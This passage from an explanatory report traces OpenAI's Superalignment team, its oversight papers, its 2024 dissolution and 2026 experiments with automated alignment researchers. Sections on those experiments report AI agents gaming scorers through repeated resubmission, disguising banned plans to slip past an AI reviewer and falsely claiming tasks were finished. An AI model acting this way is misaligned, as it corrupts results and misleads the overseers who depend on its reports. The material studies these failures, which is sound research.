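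Critics trained only on code without planted bugs did much worse, even at finding natural bugs. The researchers suspected this was because the contractors agreed less about which critiques were good when they had no known bug to refer to.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with natural bugs and in more than 80% on code with planted bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. The researchers thought that some people could surely beat the model, but these reviewers were typical of those who produced ChatGPT's training data.

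CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false claims. They mainly helped by removing false alarms, which is useful with an honest critic but offers little protection against one that deliberately leaves out a bug.

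The researchers also ran a simpler version of CriticGPT, which wrote one critique instead of choosing the best of several, on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor reviewed a "flawless" answer without a critique, they gave it a similarly low rating 6% of the time.

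The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. If it had flagged half of all the answers, for example, the serious problems would amount to 12% of the total. Still, the critic had trained on code and most of the answers were not code, so the result shows that the skill carried over to other work.

McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better-trained models, but they did not test this by training a model with the critiques, because it would have cost too much. The programs were usually short, whereas an automated researcher might produce code spread over many files. They described critique as only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and did not know whether it would support the later steps.

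### Making a solution easier to check

Another way to help a reviewer is to make the work itself clearer. Kirchner and colleagues first showed that training can make it less clear. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school maths problems, its answers improved, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

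The researchers then set up a game between two models. A small model, the verifier, judges whether a solution is correct. A larger one, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles, helpful or sneaky. It earns a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the latest solutions, so that it learns from the wrong solutions that fooled the previous one.

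The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds. When it had about a hundredth of the prover's computing scale, none of the attacks the researchers tried after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. The helpful prover's solutions were about as easy for people to check as the original model's, and it solved substantially more problems, though fewer than the model trained only for right answers. The researchers called this shortfall a "legibility tax".

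The researchers were surprised that solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check. This is encouraging for scalable oversight, since training against a small model is much cheaper than collecting human ratings. The evidence that people found the sneaky solutions harder to judge is weaker because it came from a pilot study that the researchers acknowledged had design flaws.

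The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier was only a ten-thousandth of the prover's scale, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were unclear. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. Better settings might have fixed both problems, but the first is a warning for a plan in which people fall further behind the models they check.

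A more basic limit is that the method needs the correct final answer to every training problem, which is available for grade-school maths but not for alignment research. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that clear reasoning learned in subjects with known answers might carry over to other subjects, but they trained on a single dataset and did not test this.

### The grants programme

The team also tried to get researchers outside OpenAI to work on the problem. The $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants programme offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs, according to OpenAI's call for proposals.

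A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half of the $10 million came from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of OpenAI's partner Eric Schmidt, but gave no source. If so, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million. OpenAI published the call for applications before choosing any recipients, so the call shows what kinds of research the company wanted, including weak-to-strong generalization, but not what the money achieved.

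### Parts of the plan the papers did not test

None of the four papers reports a full version of the plan's adversarial test. The sneaky prover comes closest, because researchers deliberately trained it to deceive a verifier. But it wrote incorrect maths solutions only when told to, and the verifier had been trained on similar solutions. The plan called for a model that concealed its goal from its overseers, and for checks that had played no part in the model's training.

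The papers also don't include an automated search for bad behaviour, which was another of the plan's checks. Gao and colleagues developed a way to look inside a model, but did not use it to tell an aligned model from a misaligned one. The four groups worked on separate tasks, so the papers don't show whether their methods would work together on one model.

None of the papers presented an automated alignment researcher. CriticGPT could help people review small pieces of code, but it didn't choose experiments or carry out research. The team's first milestone was not due until mid-2025, so this was not a missed deadline.

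## Why was the team dissolved after ten months?

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, the same week its two leaders resigned. The team had been losing influence inside the company since November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman.

### From the board crisis to the dissolution

On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and other board members dismissed Altman. Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had prepared a document for the board on Altman's alleged dishonesty. Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* gives its length as 52 pages. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. The complaints in that account concern lying and setting executives against each other, not the Superalignment team's budget.

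Hundreds of employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, moved to hire Altman. Within days, Sutskever signed a petition for Altman's return because he feared the company would otherwise be destroyed, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). Altman came back, and Sutskever lost his seat on the board.

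According to some reports, Sutskever continued to co-lead the Superalignment team remotely after that. Kahn's sources denied this, saying that after Thanksgiving (23 November) Sutskever had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it. If they are right, the team had both its leaders for less than five of its ten months.

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team and a co-author of its weak-to-strong paper, reportedly for leaking information (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He also said OpenAI had earlier given him a formal warning for telling board members that the company's security was too weak. OpenAI denied firing him for raising those concerns.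 Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the document.

On 14 May, OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki would succeed him as chief scientist. Leike posted "I resigned" within hours. Hetzner dates that post to 14 May and Popular Science to 15 May, probably because it was late evening in California and already the next day further east. Kahn dates the resignation to Friday 17 May, but that was when Leike explained his decision, a day after he stopped work.

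Also on 17 May, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it would no longer keep the team as a separate unit. It said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). The company reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members to other groups.

### Leike's reasons and OpenAI's reply

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time, until they reached "a breaking point". He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI had announced GPT-4o, a flagship model with a lifelike voice, that same week.

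Jan Leike wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reproduces his list of neglected subjects, which includes security, monitoring, confidentiality and societal impact as well as alignment, so his complaint went well beyond the treatment of his own team.

Sutskever made no such complaint when he left. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and that he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally. His message is weak evidence that he was satisfied with OpenAI's approach to safety, because it also endorsed Altman's leadership even though Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence against him. Kahn describes how OpenAI also made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back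 their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about that provision, that OpenAI had never tried to enforce it, and that the company would change it.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on 18 May. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* gives the full text. They wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model, and that it might delay releases to meet its standard. Because they couldn't imagine every future scenario, they wanted "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". They called scalable oversight a hard, unsolved problem and promised safety research "targeting different timescales". They did not mention the compute pledge or the four-year goal, or explain why the team had to close.

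Kahn took the reply to mean that OpenAI would put more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical approaches to future ones. "Theoretical" is misleading, since the Superalignment team's researchers also experimented on existing models. Tests before a release are meant to establish whether that model is safe enough to release, while the team wanted to know whether a method would keep working once models were smarter than the people checking them. Better release testing would not necessarily answer that question.

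### Should safety researchers have their own team?

Some people who worried about AI safety thought the reorganisation was sensible. Several safety experts told Aaron Holmes of The Information that separating the team from OpenAI's other researchers might have been a problem all along, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Integration could also make safety work more effective, because alignment methods are useful only if the people who train models adopt them, and researchers who sit with those people can spot problems early enough to change the training.

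Urgent work could crowd out long-term work. Suppose a manager has ten researchers, two of them on superalignment, and a new model is due in two months. It is reasonable to move those two to fix the new model's faults, and just as reasonable to do so again before the next launch. The long-term research can then disappear without anyone choosing to end it, whereas closing a separate team is a decision people can see and question. Holmes thought critics had good reason to be sceptical of the new structure, which also appeared to put more power directly under Altman.

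The law professor Salib (2024) gave a harsher judgement in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*. He rejected the possibility that the team had become unnecessary and its leaders were only trying to stay relevant, because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable. He also argued that ten months was far too short a time to justify disbanding the team, even if OpenAI had honestly come to think AGI was less dangerous.

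Salib makes a good case that the problem had not gone away, but his conclusion that OpenAI had abandoned safety is less convincing, because the company reassigned the researchers instead of dismissing them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI and a critic of the company, acknowledged that some who stayed could work on similar projects in their new teams (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). OpenAI also published three of the team's four papers that summer, though the researchers had probably done much of that work before May.

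### Which explanation fits the evidence?

The team's loss of political support best explains the timing. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for compute. Most of them said the compute shortage grew worse after the board crisis, when he lost that standing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization* relays a report that Sutskever's departure was the "final straw" for Leike. OpenAI confirmed the dissolution three days after it announced Sutskever's departure.

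This explanation is incomplete. One of Kahn's sources said the team had been short of compute from the start, when Sutskever was still chief scientist and a board member. OpenAI could also have kept the team under a new leader. John Schulman was a plausible candidate, since he had helped write the company's 2022 alignment plan and soon became its head of alignment science.

Leike's explanation was that OpenAI put products first. OpenAI turned down the team's requests for compute, which supports his account. A chip running a long-term experiment can't train or run the next product at the same time, so some conflict was likely even if every executive cared about safety.

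Schulman is the main source for the opposing view. In a post quoted by TechRound when he left for Anthropic in August 2024, he wrote that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research" and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". Schulman had previously co-led the team that refined models for ChatGPT and had run alignment for less than three months, so he knew less than Leike about how the Superalignment team had fared. But Altman had already promised to change the exit agreements, so it is harder to dismiss the statement as something Schulman had to write. Schulman and Leike could both be right if OpenAI was more willing to fund alignment work on its current models than research on superintelligence.

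OpenAI's official explanation was that alignment research would go better inside the wider research division. This accounts for why it spread the researchers across other groups, but not for why it did so the week the team's leaders resigned. The explanation would be more persuasive if OpenAI had argued for it before the resignations. OpenAI also created another separate team, Mission Alignment, four months later, so it had no general objection to specialised groups.

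The vagueness of the goal made the team easier to close, because nobody could show whether the research was on schedule and OpenAI could move the staff without admitting that it had given anything up. That doesn't mean the vagueness caused the closure. No executive publicly blamed it, and many vague projects survive for years when someone powerful supports them.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* raised another possibility, that OpenAI had overestimated the risk of AGI. But Altman and Brockman wrote in their reply that "the future is going to be harder than the past", which suggests otherwise. OpenAI had also just promoted Pachocki, who already expected to see machines smarter than himself.

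The team was most likely dissolved because it lost its protector in November, lost arguments over compute during the winter and spring, and lost its remaining leader in May. OpenAI then chose not to rebuild it. These events did not reflect a judgment that the research had failed. The first milestone was not due until mid-2025, and Altman and Brockman did not claim failure.

### Would a checkable endpoint have protected it?

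An endpoint due in July 2027 would probably not have saved the team, because the researchers would have had no test to pass in their first ten months, while OpenAI's leaders were reviewing compute budgets every quarter. The team needed earlier results that outsiders could check.

If OpenAI had promised that an outside panel would report in March 2024 on how many deliberately misaligned models the team's methods could detect, a good result would have helped Leike argue for more chips. OpenAI would also have had to explain the missing report if it had closed the team before then. But a bad result might have given executives a reason to end the project sooner, and early failures are likely in research on a problem that nobody knows how to solve. A milestone like this protects a team only if its sponsors have agreed beforehand to tolerate some failures.

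The later history of OpenAI's Preparedness team suggests how much a written standard can do. The team assessed models for catastrophic risks, and OpenAI had adopted a Preparedness Framework for this work in 2023. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI denied this, saying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

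Both sides agree that OpenAI had divided responsibility among senior staff by subject, but they dispute whether to call this disbanding. OpenAI made the change despite having a written framework. Unlike the four-year goal, that framework gave outsiders a document they could hold the company to, whoever does the work.

### Where the people and the research went

Leike announced on 28 May 2024 that he was joining Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission". In the post, reproduced in Windows Central's *OpenAI forms a new safety team led by CEO Sam Altman*, he wrote that his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, but he set no deadline for the work. All three were central parts of OpenAI's plan, so a competitor took up much of the programme within two weeks of the team's dissolution.

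Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to develop advanced AI safely. Its most recent valuation, in April 2025, was $32 billion, according to Observer. Because the company is secretive about its work, that valuation reflects investors' confidence in Sutskever more than any known progress on alignment.

Many of their colleagues left too. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up", not a coordinated protest. Goldman's list of those who had gone includes Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had led the work on weak-to-strong generalization and prover-verifier games, and Jeffrey Wu, a co-author of the 2022 alignment plan. Kokotajlo's estimate covers more than the Superalignment team, and he had himself left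 in April, but OpenAI lost considerable experience through the named departures alone. Schulman, who had succeeded Leike, also left within three months.

At the end of May 2024, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on safety decisions. Its job did not include alignment research, though Fortune (2024) described it as a new team with the same charge as the Superalignment team. Altman and three other directors, half of the board, led the committee, and Schulman and other senior staff also sat on it.

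OpenAI's later safety teams did not last long either. In October 2024, the company broke up its AGI Readiness team, which had studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in May 2026 that OpenAI offered the team's members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. Piedmont Exedra's account of her testimony also dates the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, but OpenAI had already confirmed it in May 2024.

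Altman announced the Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, on 25 September 2024. It was meant to keep the company true to its mission and did not replace the technical research. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, and by July Achiam had left the company, according to 凤凰网's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026), a Chinese news report.

### Did OpenAI withdraw the four-year goal?

OpenAI does not appear to have formally withdrawn the four-year goal. In May 2024 a spokesperson told CNN that reassigning the team's members would help the company better achieve its superalignment goals, according to WebJosh's *OpenAI announces new safety board after employee revolt*. This implied the goal still stood, but the reported statement didn't mention the deadline. When Jason Kwon reaffirmed the compute pledge to the senators two months later, he left out the four-year limit.

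Leike had promised in 2023 that his team would tell the public if it missed its goal. He now works for a competitor, and OpenAI does not seem to have assigned anyone else to report in July 2027.

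## Can AI systems do alignment research, and can people trust the results?

The four-year plan required AI systems that could do alignment research, and people needed good reason to trust the results. Nobody could test this properly in 2023, when GPT-4 was of little use even as a research assistant. By 2026, AI agents (models that work through a long task on their own, writing and running code) could carry out whole experiments, and Anthropic had used some of them for alignment research. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, both former members of the Superalignment team, took part in that work.

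Anthropic designed these experiments, used its own Claude models as the researchers, and scored the results. It released the code for the two main experiments, so outsiders can try to repeat them, but Anthropic itself reported every figure from them.

### Agents that improved weak supervision

In the first main experiment, nine Claude agents worked on the question the Superalignment team had studied in its first paper, which was how well a strong model can do if it learns only from a weaker model's flawed labels. Anthropic announced the experiment in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues described it in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The strong model, or student, had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. This resembles the reward modelling task on which OpenAI's students had usually recovered only about 10% of the performance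 gap.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result recovered 23% of the gap. The agents then devised and tested their own methods, sharing findings and code on a forum. Their best method recovered 97% within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

The agents had about seven times as many hours as the two people, who worked eight hours a day for a week, or 112 hours in total. The two people were also tuning known methods rather than looking for new ones.

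The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring program as often as they liked, and they used this to cheat. They would change a single uncertain answer and submit again. If the score rose, they knew the new answer was right without having solved the question. They also trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. On a coding task, they ignored the supervisor and ran the programs to see which ones worked. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them.

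This makes the 97% hard to take at face value, but some of the methods did work. The researchers tested two of them on maths and coding problems that the agents had not used during development. The best method worked on both, while the other worked only on maths.

A third method had recovered 78% of the gap, but when the researchers used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to tell from noise. They suspected that they had not drawn out the model's own preferences well enough. The Decoder reported that the results had vanished in production. That is a fair description of this method's result, but Wen and colleagues did not report a production test of the method that scored 97%.

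### Ten known alignment failures

Anthropic's broader experiment appeared in August 2026 as Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The three researchers later retitled it *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which claims less and describes the work better. A smaller project that March, by Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already used an agent to reduce problems such as political bias. Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that researchers had studied widely:

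| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's belief instead of holding to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised by a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that conflicts with what it otherwise treats as true |
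| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people because of their demographic group |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

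For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small public model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours. The rules barred them from training the model to imitate a stronger one, so the improvement had to come from the method.

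Like the performance gap recovered, the score for each benchmark (a standard test) measured how much of a gap a method closed, in this case the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. If a model tells the truth under pressure in 60% of cases before training and 90% afterwards, the method has closed 30 of the 40 percentage points, or 75% of the gap. The researchers used a geometric mean to combine the scores from the three to five benchmarks for each failure. With two benchmarks, for example, closing 90% of one gap and 10% of the other gives √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. A method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

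The top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The chosen methods also did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimized for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so the approach depends on people having already built several good tests for each failure.

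### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had published on at least one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop a proposal. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reported that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

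The authors do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the people could not revise their ideas. Each person submitted a proposal, which the authors implemented without showing that person the result, while the agents learned from every attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the ability checks scored above zero, so any passing agent idea that did would beat them. A researcher who had seen the first version fail would probably have fixed some of those ideas.

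The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the best score in any large set is partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation typically moved each score by 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points above the true value. Chen and colleagues note this bias, and add that researchers at the leading laboratories, with more time and resources, might have done better than the 28.

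They see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, against $150 for a human researcher, so using agents to search can be worthwhile even if they search inefficiently.

It is less clear how much direction people need to give. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas and 30 without them, and the two groups did about equally well. But Wen and colleagues found that their nine agents did much better when each began with a different, vague direction, because otherwise they all drifted towards the same few methods. Detailed plans written in advance did not help in that experiment.

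### Cheating, and a test on a stronger model

After automated checks, Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a banned plan to get it past the AI reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported method.

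The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Opus 4.8 did the research and also made the final decision on each flagged attempt, so the judge may share some of the researcher's blind spots. Chen and colleagues noted that these agents were not trying hard to evade detection and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

Their last experiment came closest to the core of the 2023 plan, in which each generation of AI helps align the next. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 the job of aligning an early version of Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability (158 against 156). Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the early version's alignment score in Petri to 65%, close to the released model's 72%.

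This result is encouraging for the plan, with some large qualifications. The early version had already received some alignment training. The agent could write training data but not invent training methods. Petri provided both the score the agent was optimizing and the final comparison, and both covered only the ten chosen failures. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements from any of their experiments would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers now make models much more capable.

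### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's main claim is about AI research in general. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, built an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman had set this target in October 2025, along with a second target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

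In mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of activity for every workday of human labour in its research organization. As eWeek points out, this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs for a day adds the same amount to the total whether it solves the problem or produces nothing useful.

The success rates are more informative. They rose between January and July, but people still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Another AI system decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities.

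OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. The skills overlap, since both kinds of work involve writing code and running experiments. But the announcement includes no separate measurements for alignment research. Helping engineers train a better model doesn't show that a system can determine whether the model is safe.

### When the question is open-ended

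An outside study published that summer suggests that much depends on the kind of task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper, partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resemble its training data.

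Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for computing. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering with almost no help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their judgement was much worse. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside its model, found that none worked and concluded that no working signal existed, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". Neither agent spent half of its budget for model use.

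The agents also had AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. None of the agents' fifteen rounds of review recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better design. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may already be better at judging research than at doing it. They can't be sure, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

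The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had answered the same questions themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way in a repeat of one experiment, so the problem was not unique to Claude. The main runs used Opus 4.8, the model behind Chen and colleagues' agents. Opus 4.8 did well when people had already decided what to measure, but badly when it had to work out what evidence would answer the question.

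### Can people check the work?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that researchers can automate empirical work sooner than conceptual work, because experiments give them feedback that makes it easier to check. Conceptual work rests on arguments that experts may judge differently. Carlsmith hoped that automated empirical research would make the conceptual problems easier. He thought people had a real chance of automating alignment research safely, though he saw many ways to fail.

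Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute are more worried. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that the plan could fail even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. They worry about tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding whether an experiment on a weak model is evidence about a much stronger one.

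They expect AI researchers' errors on these tasks to be harder to find than people's. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The mistakes may also be unlike human ones. In their example, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model could detect from the name that it is being tested, and a reviewer might not think to check the file name.

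Bowkis and colleagues add that a set of correct papers can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a new model is misaligned. Ten papers each test it. An aligned model passes every test, and a misaligned one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent and the model passes them all, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 0.1%:

(1/2)^10 / (1 + (1/2)^10) ≈ 0.001

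Now suppose all ten papers rest on one assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false a misaligned model passes everything. The chance that a misaligned model passes all ten tests becomes:

0.9 × (1/2)^10 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

The chance that the model is misaligned is then 0.101/1.101, or about 9%, roughly 90 times as high. Another thousand papers with the same assumption would hardly reduce that chance. Copies of one AI system are especially likely to produce papers that share an assumption, because the copies have the same training and therefore make many of the same mistakes.

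Leike had offered several replies in *Alignment is not solved*, published before the institute's paper. He wrote that people will be able to follow what a human-level automated researcher is doing, because alignment research is their own field. Many parts of it already have measures of progress, such as the performance gap recovered. Models that lack good judgement about what to study can try many things and let people filter the results, and they can repeat the most interesting experiments several times.

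A reader commented on the post that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would make the same ones. This is a good objection to relying on repetition. If an experiment succeeded by luck, running it again will probably expose that, but if the model misunderstands what the experiment measures, repeating it won't reveal the mistake. Using models from different companies would help somewhat, though they also learn from much of the same text. The reader also pointed out that all of the work requires judgement, even choosing which results to plot, so people can't just separate out the difficult parts and check only those.

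The experiments provide some evidence for each side. Wen and colleagues said they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them, which supports Leike's premise that research is easier to judge than to do. But they expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people can't easily verify. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed 29% of the time that it had finished. People can catch this as long as they can read the code and the model's reasoning, but OpenAI has found its newest model's reasoning harder to monitor.

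### The milestones for 2025 and 2026

Leike had wanted his team to know by mid-2025 which techniques would make an automated researcher trustworthy, leaving little to do but engineering. OpenAI had closed the team by then, and the field as a whole did not meet the milestone either. Leike writes that earlier in 2025, models trained with reinforcement learning made him nervous enough to write a memo about them inside Anthropic. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 had shown record rates of deception. The models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in the second half of the year did much better in audits, and simple changes to the training data had nearly eliminated some kinds of misbehaviour.

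Those improvements came too late for the milestone, and they concerned models whose work people could still understand. Hard tasks without clear answers were still a research problem. Anthropic's scalable oversight researchers spent a good part of 2025 on them and, by Leike's account, made little progress and didn't know why.

The milestone for mid-2026, a mostly finished automated alignment researcher, is partly met. Agents can search for fixes to failures that people can already measure, and Leike reports that Claude writes almost all of his team's research code. But agents can't yet be relied on to choose a good question or recognise a dead end. In 2023, Leike made the milestone conditional on capable enough models existing. That excuses some of the shortfall, because the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found were mostly failures of ability, but it doesn't excuse the cheating in Anthropic's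 experiments, where agents were able to do the work and took shortcuts anyway.

Productivity gains were also far below what the plan assumed. In an informal poll around November 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. A manager willing to give up one researcher in four thinks the tools make each of the others at least a third more productive. Models have improved since then, but Leike's original aim of automating 99% of the work implied a gain closer to a hundredfold.

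OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment team's deadline for using one to solve superintelligence alignment.

### Is the field convinced?

Sutskever and Leike wrote in 2023 that the team would have to convince the machine learning and safety community that it had succeeded. Three years later the field has become more hopeful, but neither it nor Leike is convinced. He calls himself more optimistic than ever and thinks the automated alignment researcher is "in sight", but he calls aligning systems that people can no longer understand "an unsolved problem".

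Some researchers go further than he does. Transformer reported in early 2026 that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his job in AI safety because he thought existing methods would be enough to keep AI under human control. David Dalrymple, who runs a research programme at a British government agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Both were influenced by how well current models behave. Garriga-Alonso also thinks that training on human writing gives models a good understanding of human values from the start.

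Most of those who disagree accept that current models behave fairly well. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, calls them "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. According to Transformer, he agrees with Leike that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, expects many methods to stop working once systems are that capable. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

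Concern had grown by September. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki urged AI companies to slow down and called for mandatory safety rules the same weekend that OpenAI announced its research intern. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that an Anthropic researcher resigned a few days later and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

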